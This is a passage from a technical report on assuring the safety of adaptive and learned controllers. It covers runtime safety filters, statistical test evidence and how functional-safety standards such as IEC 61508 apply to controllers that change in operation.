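Suppose engineers set the threshold at 4.05, but the true coefficient is 2.5. The plant then cannot recover beyond 4, so it is already unrecoverable when it reaches the threshold. This is a serious problem for adaptive control, because the changes in the plant that make adaptation useful can also shrink the set of states from which it can recover. The safety case therefore still needs limits on the plant, even though it no longer needs them on the learned parameters.

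The reaction time must include the wait for the next measurement. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, switches to the fallback controller when the plant could leave its safe region within two sampling periods. With a 0.05-second period, that rule would lower the first threshold in the table from 4.05 to 3.19.

Such thresholds are often too cautious. At x = 4.2 the learned controller may already be commanding −10, in which case switching would gain nothing. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows with a counterexample that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can rule out safe uses of the untrusted controller.

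### Filters that correct each command

An action filter checks the command as well as the state. One common type uses a control barrier function h, which is at least zero at every safe state and negative elsewhere. For a plant x' = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h may fall quickly far from the boundary but not at all on it. To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave at least one available command that satisfies the inequality in each safe state. If the proposed command violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

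To keep x below 4 in the example, take h = 4 − x and α(h) = 5h. The inequality becomes

u ≤ 20 − 7x

Unlike a Simplex switch, the filter intervenes gradually. A command of 10 passes unchanged until x reaches 1.43. The filter reduces it to −1 at x = 3 and to −8 at x = 4, which holds the plant still. A mirror-image condition protects the other side.

The filter, like the switching threshold, depends on the plant model. If the coefficient is really 2.5, a command of −8 at x = 4 still lets x rise by 2 per second, and the plant leaves the recoverable set.

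While the filter is limiting the command, it also acts as a controller with a gain of 7, whatever gain the learned controller has reached. As shown earlier, a delay of 0.2 seconds makes gains above about 6.6 unstable, so with that delay the filter itself would cause a growing oscillation. With α(h) = 4h its gain would be 6, but it would start limiting full commands at x = 1. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated aircraft, where the filter kept the pitch rate within its limits but did not in general preserve the original controller's robustness.

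A filter can also satisfy its constraint while causing other failures. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can make internal states diverge. For example, a two-wheeled robot can hold its tilt at the permitted limit only by driving faster and faster. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filter can also create new resting points, some of them stable, where the plant stops before reaching its goal.

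A predictive filter does not need a formula for the whole recoverable set. Before accepting a command, it simulates the plant executing that command and the fallback then taking over. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe. At x = 4.5, a command of 0 held for 0.05 seconds takes the example plant to 4.97, where the fallback can still recover it, so the filter accepts the command. A command of 2 takes the plant to 5.08, so the filter rejects it. The margin after the accepted command is small, and the fallback would need more than two seconds to bring x down to 2.5.

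The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up, and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. In May 2016 it recovered an aircraft whose student pilot had lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g.

In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) let the untrusted controller leave the region that the fallback can protect, provided it first supplies a sequence of commands that leads back. The filter checks the sequence by simulating it, then stores it and executes only the first command. If the next proposed sequence fails the check, the filter runs the rest of the stored one and then switches permanently to the fallback.

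When the plant changes, engineers using a predictive filter can update the simulation instead of recomputing the recoverable set. But someone has to detect the change first, and prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated path.

Filters designed for adaptive control have to allow for the period before the controller has adapted. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) applies its safety condition to the reference model, which engineers know exactly, and adds a margin for the difference between the model and the plant. In the earlier example of model reference adaptive control, the proof allowed tracking errors of up to 0.95, so such a filter would have to keep the model within 3.05 to keep the plant within 4. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that looser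 bounds on the unknown parameters tend to make its filter more cautious during adaptation. *LBA-CBF* (2026) adapts quickly by comparing a bank of candidate models, but its guarantee requires an adequate bank and a filter that can always find a permitted command. The paper leaves methods for ensuring either condition to future work.

### Narrowing the limits from data

A filter built for the worst possible plant will often intervene unnecessarily. The proofs with symbolic limits in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, mentioned earlier, address this. One example is a train that has to stop before a fixed point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and nobody knows θ or φ exactly. If B is the strongest braking command, the train can count on a deceleration of at least

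θ_low · B − φ_high

Suppose B is 1 m/s², θ is at least 0.6 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s². The train can then decelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more, so it needs at most 400 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If further measurements establish that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed stopping distance drops to about 235 metres, and the shield (the filter in this design) lets the train brake later.

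Before operation, the designers prove that the shield keeps the train safe for any correct limits, that it can always offer at least one safe command, and that tighter limits never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. They also prove that each rule for deriving limits from measurements is sound. During operation, only the numerical limits change.

Because measurements are noisy, each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield starts with a safety budget, such as a total failure probability of one in a million, and every statistical update uses part of it. If each measurement has a noise level of 0.1 and an update is allowed a one in 100 million chance of being wrong, a limit based on one measurement needs a margin of 0.56. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.056.

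A learned program may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must not base these choices on the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the most favourable measurement. The shield also prohibits reusing a measurement in a later control cycle, because earlier measurements may have influenced where the train went next.

The experiments covered five simulated settings with trains, a robot crossing a river and an aircraft avoiding another. Without a shield, the learning agents crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, and in four settings they still sometimes crashed afterwards. With a shield, they never crashed. Narrowing the limits improved performance. In the aircraft example, the average score was 6.6 with the adaptive shield, 4.5 with fixed limits and 6.7 without a shield. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the computing time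 during training.

These simulations met the assumptions of the proofs, so the absence of crashes is stronger evidence that the implementation is correct than that the assumptions hold in practice. The most important assumption for an adapting controller is that θ and φ stay constant, because the shield only ever tightens their limits. Worn brakes would make those limits wrong, as unhitching the trailer did for the car. A second version, for tracks of unknown slope, loosens its slope estimate as the train moves away from where it was measured. Brake wear would need a similar rule that loosens the limits with time or use.

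The budget also applies to each run separately. Most of the experiments allowed a failure probability of one in 10 million per run. A railway with a million such runs a year would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure each year.

### When safety stops depending on the controller

If the filter works for any command, the controller behind it should not matter. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when this is true. Their theorem covers any source of commands, including one that knows the plant's exact state and is trying to cause an accident. It has three main conditions:

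- **The whole admitted set is safe.** At each step, the filter calculates a set of permitted commands. Every command in it must keep the plant within its limits and leave the fallback able to take over.
- **No bypass.** The plant executes a proposed command only if it belongs to the set. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The controller has no other route to the actuators.
- **A design-time certificate.** Engineers have shown before operation that the plant stays safe as long as it receives only permitted commands and correctly timed fallback actions.

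The probability of a safety violation is then at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the filter's range of possible states. εₜ is the probability that the calculation at step t allows a command that is unsafe for some state in that range, and η is the probability that the certificate does not hold. None of these terms depends on the controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it, even during a run, without changing the bound.

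The first condition is stricter than testing each command as it arrives. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 per cent of the time, and a controller that proposes only unsafe commands keeps trying until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the test accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95^k

This is 40 per cent for 10 candidates and 92 per cent for 50. If the errors always occur together, retrying makes no difference. An adaptation law that treated each rejection as an error to correct would also retry, one step at a time.

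The per-step error εₜ accumulates, so at 50 steps a second, an εₜ of one in a million adds 0.18 to the bound in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation that makes εₜ exactly zero, leaving only the state estimate and the certificate as sources of risk. Simplex is a special case of the theorem with one candidate per step and a fully known state. The theorem also covers barrier filters if the state is known and the model is correct.

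### What the filter cannot observe

A second theorem limits what any filter can achieve when its sensors cannot fully distinguish two conditions. Suppose a command is safe for an intact aircraft but unsafe for a damaged one. Then

P(admit it when damaged) + P(refuse it when intact) + δ ≥ 1

where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the available data separate the two conditions. If δ is 0.3 and the filter may admit the command on a damaged aircraft at most 1 per cent of the time, it must refuse the command on an intact aircraft at least 69 per cent of the time. If δ is zero, no amount of data or computing power helps.

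The filter can still be safe if it admits only commands that are safe in both conditions. In the example plant, suppose x is 3.5, the filter acts every 0.05 seconds, and the coefficient could be 2 or 2.5. Every available command is safe if the coefficient is 2, but if it is 2.5, the command must stay below about 0.6. The filter therefore has to apply that limit whichever coefficient is correct. Engineers could instead rule out the larger coefficient with evidence gathered before operation, or have the system hand control to the fallback.

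The first theorem removes the need to enumerate an adapting controller's settings, and the safety case can leave out the adaptation law. But the guarantee no longer follows if the adaptation also controls the filter. The filter can use the controller's estimate of the plant without harm if that estimate can only remove commands from a set the filter has already verified. If the estimate can add commands, or if high confidence lets the controller skip the check, the safety case has to cover the adaptation again. The parametric shield can loosen its restrictions only because its designers proved each update rule separately.

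The theorem also assumes a single filter. Wan and colleagues write that the probability would have to be recalculated for several filters on separate channels, such as one for an aircraft's engines and another for its control surfaces.

### The handover

When the fallback takes over, the command can change abruptly, in the example from +10 to −10 at x = 4.05. A fader moves gradually from one controller's command to the other's, but the plant keeps drifting during the change. If the command moves steadily from +10 to −10 over 0.2 seconds, the fade has to start by x = 3.24. With the monitor's reaction time of 0.05 seconds included, the threshold falls from 4.05 to 2.46. An actuator that needs 0.2 seconds to reverse has the same effect, even without a fader.

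Wong, Schierman and colleagues studied switching between an advanced controller and a fallback in a simulated NASA jet engine in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*. The advanced controller regulated thrust, which it estimated with a self-tuning model. The fallback regulated engine pressure ratio, which a real engine can measure. The researchers gave the fan-speed sensor a constant error of −500 revolutions per minute and let the advanced controller resume once the monitored values had stayed within limits for one second. Control then switched back and forth for most of the run, and the fan speed oscillated. The fallback brought the monitored values back within limits each time, but the sensor error remained. When the monitor also checked the model's prediction errors, control returned to the advanced controller only twice.

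Some engine values also overshot their limits after a switch, because the fan and compressor take time to change speed. The study did not cover the hardest handovers. A typical take-off throttle movement lasts about 0.15 seconds, but it always triggered the engine's own protection logic, so the researchers stretched it to 5 seconds.

A stricter condition for returning control can prevent repeated switching, as *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) explains. In the example, the fallback might take over at 4.05 and return control only below 1. A latched design keeps the fallback active until a separate release condition holds, such as approval by a human operator.

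An adaptive controller can also adapt incorrectly while a filter or fallback is overriding its commands. Suppose the cruise control from earlier commands 50 extra points of throttle, but the filter allows only 10, and the car's speed rises by 1 km/h. If the adaptation law divides that increase by 50, it estimates b at 0.02 instead of 0.1 and computes a gain of 50 instead of 10. The law should use the command that reached the engine, or pause until the controller regains control.

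### When no fallback exists

Damage can make the fallback ineffective just when the aircraft needs it. In the example, damage that limits the actuator to commands between −4 and 4 shrinks the recoverable set from |x| < 5 to |x| < 2. If damage reverses the actuator's effect, the fallback pushes the plant the wrong way from every state except zero.

Auto GCAS has explicit rules against starting a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, or if the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack. These rules prevent a harmful manoeuvre, but they leave the pilot without protection in those conditions.

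Designers can provide several fallbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) considers a fallback only if the predicted state lies in the region where that fallback is safe for the plant's current parameters. The system therefore has to know those parameters, but it may not know them after sudden damage.

The fallback could also be a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a predictive filter can check each recovery path the fallback proposes and keep the last safe one in reserve, so nobody has to verify the fallback. But the check needs a model of the damaged aircraft. If only an adaptive controller can fly that aircraft and no such model exists, neither a Simplex switch nor a filter can support a claim that the controller is safe.

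### When the filter intervenes often

Every unnecessary intervention interrupts the controller's work, and people may respond by disabling the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore measured when pilots would pull up on their own and set the system to act later, less than 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible.

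*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes one way to reduce unnecessary handovers. In an earlier design, Neural Simplex, the safe controller sends limited information back to the complex one. An adaptive controller could use this information to avoid commands that the filter would reject.

Frequent interventions also reduce safety if the fallback is imperfect. Suppose it fails in one handover out of 10,000. The combination then fails about once in 10 million hours if the learned controller triggers a handover every 1,000 hours, but about once in 10,000 hours if the controller adapts badly and triggers one every hour. The theorem still holds because η has to cover any controller, including one that constantly calls on the fallback. Engineers who measured the fallback's reliability with a well-behaved controller would underestimate η. Hobbs and colleagues likewise write that these methods should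 increase confidence in safety but cannot replace some confidence in the main controller.

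## Test evidence when the controller keeps changing

Engineers usually estimate how often a system fails by running it many times and counting the failures. If the system stays the same, a series of tests without a failure supports a precise claim about its failure rate. With an adapting controller, they first have to decide what counts as one test.

### What failure-free tests show about a fixed system

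If a fixed controller fails in one test out of 1,000, its chance of passing n independent tests is

0.999^n

After 2,995 independent tests without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this means that a system that missed that target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests. It doesn't mean that the tested system has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the target. If one test fails, the same claim requires about 4,740 tests in total.

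The number of failure-free tests needed to support a claimed failure probability is roughly three divided by that probability. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to support, or 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The limit is not unreasonably strict, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

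Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that fails on one 10-hour flight in a billion. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. They fitted a trend to the faults in one experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take 340,000 years.

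Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a failure-free record predicts. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10 hours but only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000. A much stronger prediction requires evidence gathered before the test, such as a proof or a record of very similar systems.

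### What adaptation does to the count

These calculations assume that the tested system is the one in service. Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test results used as evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, and describes data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component as probably unusable. An adapting cruise control may run the same program for years while its gain changes, and a thousand tests at gains near 10 reveal little about how the car behaves at a gain of 19.

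The calculations also assume independent tests. If a controller keeps what it has learned, one bad adaptation can spoil many later trials, and a long run of good trials may mean only that the bad adaptation has not happened yet. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two numbers: x, the long-run share of trials that fail, and λ, the chance that a failure follows a failure. The chance that a failure follows a success is then

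x(1 − λ) / (1 − x)

Suppose x is 0.01, ten times the limit in the first example, and λ is 0.999, so that failures come in runs of about 1,000. After a success, the chance that the next trial fails is about 1 in 100,000. This controller has a 96 per cent chance of passing 2,995 trials in a row. If its failures were independent, the chance would be less than one in a trillion.

Salako and Zhao find that a failure-free record can give less confidence than a record with a few failures. Isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, which a perfect record can't provide. They also warn that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system may end up with even less after many successful tests.

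The controller also affects which conditions it encounters. In a car with b = 0.1, a gain of 10 removes each error within a second, so the error never exceeds the 0.9 km/h that a hill or wind can add. At a gain of 19, the same disturbances can build up an error of almost 9 km/h. The tests therefore have to run the controller and the plant together, because replaying errors recorded at a gain of 10 would never test the adapted controller on the large errors it can cause.

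Zhao and colleagues note that a constant failure rate might still be a fair approximation while the learned part evolves, if a conventional safety subsystem catches most of that part's failures. They add that learning also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch. As with the fallback that fails once in 10,000 handovers, a controller that adapts badly can raise the overall failure rate even if the subsystem stays the same.

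### Sampling whole adaptation histories

Engineers can restore independence by treating a whole adaptation history as one test. For each test, they:

1. reset the controller to its initial settings;
2. draw a plant, disturbances, sensor noise, commands and faults at random from a stated distribution;
3. run the controller and plant together for a fixed time, with adaptation switched on;
4. record a failure if the hazard occurs at any moment.

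If the hazard occurs in none of 2,995 such histories, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 histories drawn from that distribution. They need the same number of histories for one adapted parameter as for 20, because they are estimating a single probability instead of checking every setting. The other obstacle that Wilkinson and colleagues identified, having to know the correct command at each step, is also removed, because the engineers only need to check whether the car strayed more than 9 km/h from its set speed.

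The claim covers only histories of the tested length. In one of Rohrs's simulations, the output seemed to settle and then became unstable within 1,120 seconds, so ten-minute histories could have missed the failure. If the controller carries its settings over from one flight to the next, a history has to cover all the flights between resets. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that if a system's failure probability changes with time, testers would have to start it in random states representative of each moment of interest. Resetting the controller before every flight keeps the histories short but discards useful learning.

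Rare conditions need their own samples. If damage occurs on one flight in 100,000, a random sample of 2,995 flights has a 97 per cent chance of including no damage. Engineers can instead run 2,995 histories that all include damage. If none fails, the failure probability after damage is below 1 in 1,000, so damage causes a failure on fewer than one flight in 100 million. This result depends on the estimated frequency of damage and on how well the simulated damage represents real damage.

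Nguyen and Jacklin wrote in 2010 that engineers had verified neural adaptive flight controllers "over an exhaustive state space" with Monte Carlo simulation, meaning many runs with random inputs (quoted in Ladkin, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, 2024). A random sample cannot cover every state in a continuous space, so it supports a claim about a probability, not about every state.

Computing power may no longer be the main limit. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors, it simulates 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. The simulator is then the weakest part of the argument. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that a modelling assumption holds and, to be cautious, counting every violation as a failure. If engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that the simulator represents the aircraft well enough, they cannot claim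 a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 on this basis, however many histories they run.

### Searching for failures

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose the cruise control's gain is stuck at 19 in a car with b = 0.1, and each second the road adds or subtracts 0.9 km/h with equal probability. The error grows fastest when the disturbance changes direction every second, and it reaches 8 km/h after 21 seconds. A random 21-second run has about a one-in-a-million chance of following this pattern. A search program can find it in a single run by always choosing the disturbance that makes the next error larger.

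Adaptive stress testing automates such searches. A learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulation and receives a reward for causing a failure, with a penalty for unlikely disturbances. It therefore looks for the most probable sequence that leads to a failure:

maximise Σ log p(dₜ), subject to the hazard occurring

Here p(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. "Adaptive" refers to the search, which also works on fixed controllers. With an adapting controller, the search has to choose disturbances that first make the controller learn a bad setting and then exploit that setting. This may take thousands of steps, and the reward comes only at the end.

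A failure found this way disproves a claim that covers every θ in Θ, provided the simulated conditions satisfy the assumptions. It also helps the designers, because the most likely failure is usually the one to fix first. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because the program might have missed one. The engineers also cannot use the formula for independent random tests, because the program chose its tests deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini regard software stress testing mainly as a debugging aid rather than a way to measure dependability. In a safety case, a search that finds no failure can support a proof by showing that people tried to disprove its conclusion, but it cannot be used to estimate the failure rate.

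### Coverage of the learned state

In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no coverage measure or equivalence classes for the learned state. They called the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

Researchers can now measure neural coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, but this doesn't seem to close the gap in test evidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, finds that testing based mainly on neural coverage gives limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. Activating every neuron once doesn't show how the network behaves when its neurons act together, or how the plant responds.

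For small controllers, analysis can supply part of the evidence. The Lyapunov proof establishes stability for every gain from 3 to 8, so the whole range forms one equivalence class for stability. Tests at a few gains can then check that the real plant matches the model.

Engineers can also record which settings their sampled histories reach. For 20 parameters with ten levels each, 2,995 one-hour histories at 50 updates a second can reach at most about 5 in a trillion of the possible combinations. Covering every pair of levels for every two parameters is more realistic, since there are only 19,000 such pairs. Checking for missing pairs could reveal that two gains were never high together during testing. It would still miss failures that need unusual values of three or more parameters, and it wouldn't distinguish between different routes to the same setting.

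### Carrying evidence over a change

Test results from before a system changed still have some value as evidence, but engineers need to justify how much. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to do this. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method calculates the least favourable conclusion compatible with them.

Earlier evidence reduces the testing needed, even for a fixed system. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any tests, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Under the theorem by Zhao and colleagues, 830 failure-free tests then give 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The case for fewer tests is only as strong as the evidence for the initial 90 per cent confidence.

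Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply the method to a new system that engineers believe is no worse than the old one. If the old system has a known failure probability p and the assessor's confidence in "no worse" is c, the expected failure probability of the new one is at most

1 − c(1 − p)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 99 per cent, this is about 1 in 100. The remaining 1 per cent of doubt affects the result more than the old system's whole record does, because the new system might fail every time. Even a few tests can rule out such extreme cases. After 100 failure-free tests of the new system, the same worst-case calculation gives about 1.4 in 10,000.

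Littlewood and colleagues show that treating the old system's record as if it described the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 10 demands, and the improvement reduces that failure rate to once in 100. After the new system passes 100 tests, an assessor who used the old figures would expect about 3 failures in a million demands. The correct expectation is about 2,700 in a million, because a fault that causes one failure in 100 demands is much more likely to go undetected in 100 tests than one that causes one failure in 10.

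Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. They also report that after those 1,000 winter scenarios and 200 summer ones, the assessor can be at least 89.9 per cent confident that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

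That bound appears to be too high. The following belief satisfies all the stated conditions:

| Weight | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

After the same tests, this belief gives a confidence of only 0.85. With 10,000 winter scenarios instead of 1,000, the confidence drops to 0.76, which is lower than the 0.83 it gives with no winter scenarios. A long winter record without failures fits best with the possibility that the vehicle never fails in winter, and under this belief such a vehicle is unsafe in summer. Assessors who want credit for a long record therefore also need evidence about why the two situations are alike.

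Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. Earlier methods, including the one by Littlewood and colleagues, cover a replaced system, but they need time to test the replacement, and a controller that updates 50 times a second changes again before anyone can run a single test.

### Adapting, freezing and verifying again

Developers can make time to test a changing controller by separating learning from use. A copy of the controller learns from recorded data or while running alongside the active controller without commanding the plant. At intervals, developers freeze the copy, verify it as a fixed controller and release it. The safety case then covers one known version at a time, and ordinary test statistics apply to that version.

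Releasing updates on a cycle delays adaptation. With monthly releases, by the end of the first month the worn car from earlier would still have 30 per cent of each error left after one second. That may be acceptable, and a fixed gain with a wide enough margin would be adequate until the next release. But the cycle is too slow to help an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing.

Verification also has to be quick enough to repeat. At 1,000 times real time, one processor can simulate 2,995 one-hour histories in three hours. But if each of 10,000 cars has learned its own gain, testing them all takes 30,000 processor-hours per release, unless the developers combine what the cars have learned into one version.

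An automated cycle can also make the test less reliable by submitting many versions. A version that fails in one history out of 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 2,995 histories. If the learning program submits 20 such versions, each tested on fresh histories, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Developers can make the test stricter as the number of candidates grows, or limit how many the program may submit. If they test every candidate on the same histories, the program can learn to pass those particular tests.

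Small fixes don't necessarily make a controller steadily safer. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the changed system for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. In the meantime, developers can limit the harm by releasing each version to a few vehicles first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. The prediction improves as the early vehicles accumulate safe operation, but each new version needs its own argument that the earlier record applies to it.

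### Safety cases that change in operation

If the controller changes in service, its safety case could change too. A dynamic assurance case links claims to operational data, so new data can strengthen, weaken or reopen them.

*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) uses safety contracts to find claims that may no longer hold. Each contract records what a part of the system guarantees, the assumptions on which the guarantee depends, and thresholds that engineers compare with operational data. For example, a safety case might assume that a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If a fleet reports three failures in its first 50,000 hours, the chance of seeing at least that many under the assumption is 1.4 per cent. The contract identifies every claim that used the assumed rate, so the engineers can revise those claims without rebuilding the whole case.

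Reopening a claim suits assumptions that fail slowly and across a fleet. For sudden damage, the aircraft needs a runtime monitor and a fallback controller, because reopening a claim doesn't protect anyone until someone or something acts on it.

*Adaptive Safety Arguments and Explanation-Based Learning* (Timperley, Mokhtar and Howe, 2013) goes further and has the adaptive controller generate part of its own safety case. Explanation-based learning uses existing knowledge to explain why an example works, then generalises from the explanation. The controller uses it to produce both a control law and a safety argument for that law. The generated argument would fit into a larger, conventional one, which would hold in any state where the generated part remains valid.

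Software that writes a safety argument can write a wrong one. If the same mistaken model of the plant produces both the control law and the argument, they will be consistent but both wrong. Kurd and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their software for changing an engine's safety bounds in flight, where a fault in the model that predicts risk could lead to invalid plans and new risks.

A small, fixed program can check each proposed change, like the onboard checker suggested earlier for gain tables. Suppose someone fits a stronger engine to the car, and the system measures b at up to 0.12. The system proposes extending the assumed range of b to 0.12 and lowering the gain's upper limit from 19 to 15.8. The checker confirms that 0.12 × 15.8 is still below 1.9, so the original calculation holds and the error stays within 9 km/h. Engineers can verify this checker completely, so they don't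 have to trust the program that proposed the change.

The checker cannot confirm that b never exceeds 0.12, because that limit is derived from measurements that a hill or a faulty sensor can distort. The rule for deriving the limit on b therefore needs its own proof, as in the adaptive shield for trains. The system must also be unable to change the hazard limit. Otherwise, it could keep its safety case valid by raising the permitted error from 9 to 12 km/h.

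Trials have so far tested only parts of the idea of a safety case that changes during operation. The work by Abeywickrama and colleagues and by Herd and Heinemann, described earlier, does not show that such a case prevents accidents or detects its own mistakes. To test that, researchers could plant false assumptions in a simulated system and measure how many the case detects, how quickly, and how often it withdraws a true claim.

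## What functional-safety and aviation standards allow

A developer with good evidence still has to persuade an assessor or regulator, who will usually judge the evidence against published standards. Most of those standards were written for systems that stay the same after approval.

### How IEC 61508 works

Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate the risk from each hazard and decide how far the safety function has to reduce it. That decision sets the function's safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail:

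| SIL | Failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

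Suppose a furnace's flame goes out once a year, and the gas then explodes unless a valve shuts it off. If the operator can tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the valve may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which puts it in SIL 3.

A valve can fail at random because its parts wear out. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design or the way people work. The cruise control's gain of 100 on a hill is a systematic failure, because the same hill would cause it again until engineers changed the adaptation law. Such failures have no wear rate to calculate, so the standard instead grades development techniques, such as design reviews and types of testing, by how strongly it recommends them at each SIL.

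Any later modification starts with an impact analysis, in which engineers work out what the change could affect. They then return to the earliest development phase affected and repeat the verification from there.

### What still works when the controller adapts

Under strict conditions, IEC 61508 lets an operator treat the plant's ordinary controller as separate from the safety functions, so that the controller needs no SIL. The operator may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, and must support the claimed rate with data or experience. The controller must be independent of the safety functions, and engineers must have identified its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures.

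This arrangement suits an adapting controller. If the furnace's burner controller learns a bad setting, a separate valve with its own flame sensor still shuts off the gas. The limiters, monitors and fallback controllers described earlier can also be conventional safety functions, each with written requirements and a SIL.

However, as with the fallback controller earlier, a controller that adapts badly can reduce safety by triggering its protection too often. If the flame goes out every month, a valve that fails on one demand in 5,000 allows an explosion about every 417 years. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the number of demands, perhaps a lockout after the second flame failure that lasts until someone has investigated.

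The condition on foreseeable failures is harder to meet, because engineers cannot list the failures of a controller whose learned behaviour has no known bounds. When a gain has a permitted range, they can foresee that it will reach the limit and analyse how the furnace behaves there.

The modification rules also assume a fixed baseline. Taken literally, they would require an impact analysis for each of the 180,000 updates a fast controller makes in an hour. A developer could argue that the baseline is the adaptation law and Θ, as suggested earlier for versions, so a gain moving within Θ is not a modification. That seems reasonable if the verification covered every path through Θ, but an assessor doesn't have to accept it.

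Field experience loses most of its value as evidence of safety when controllers keep learning after deployment. IEC 61508 allows developers to argue that a component is "proven in use" if its record comes from the same version in similar conditions. To support a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours, they need about 3 million failure-free hours, which 1,000 furnaces running the same controller would accumulate in four months. But if each furnace has learned its own settings, those hours come from 1,000 different controllers, all of which have changed since the count began.

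### Two entries that assessors may cite

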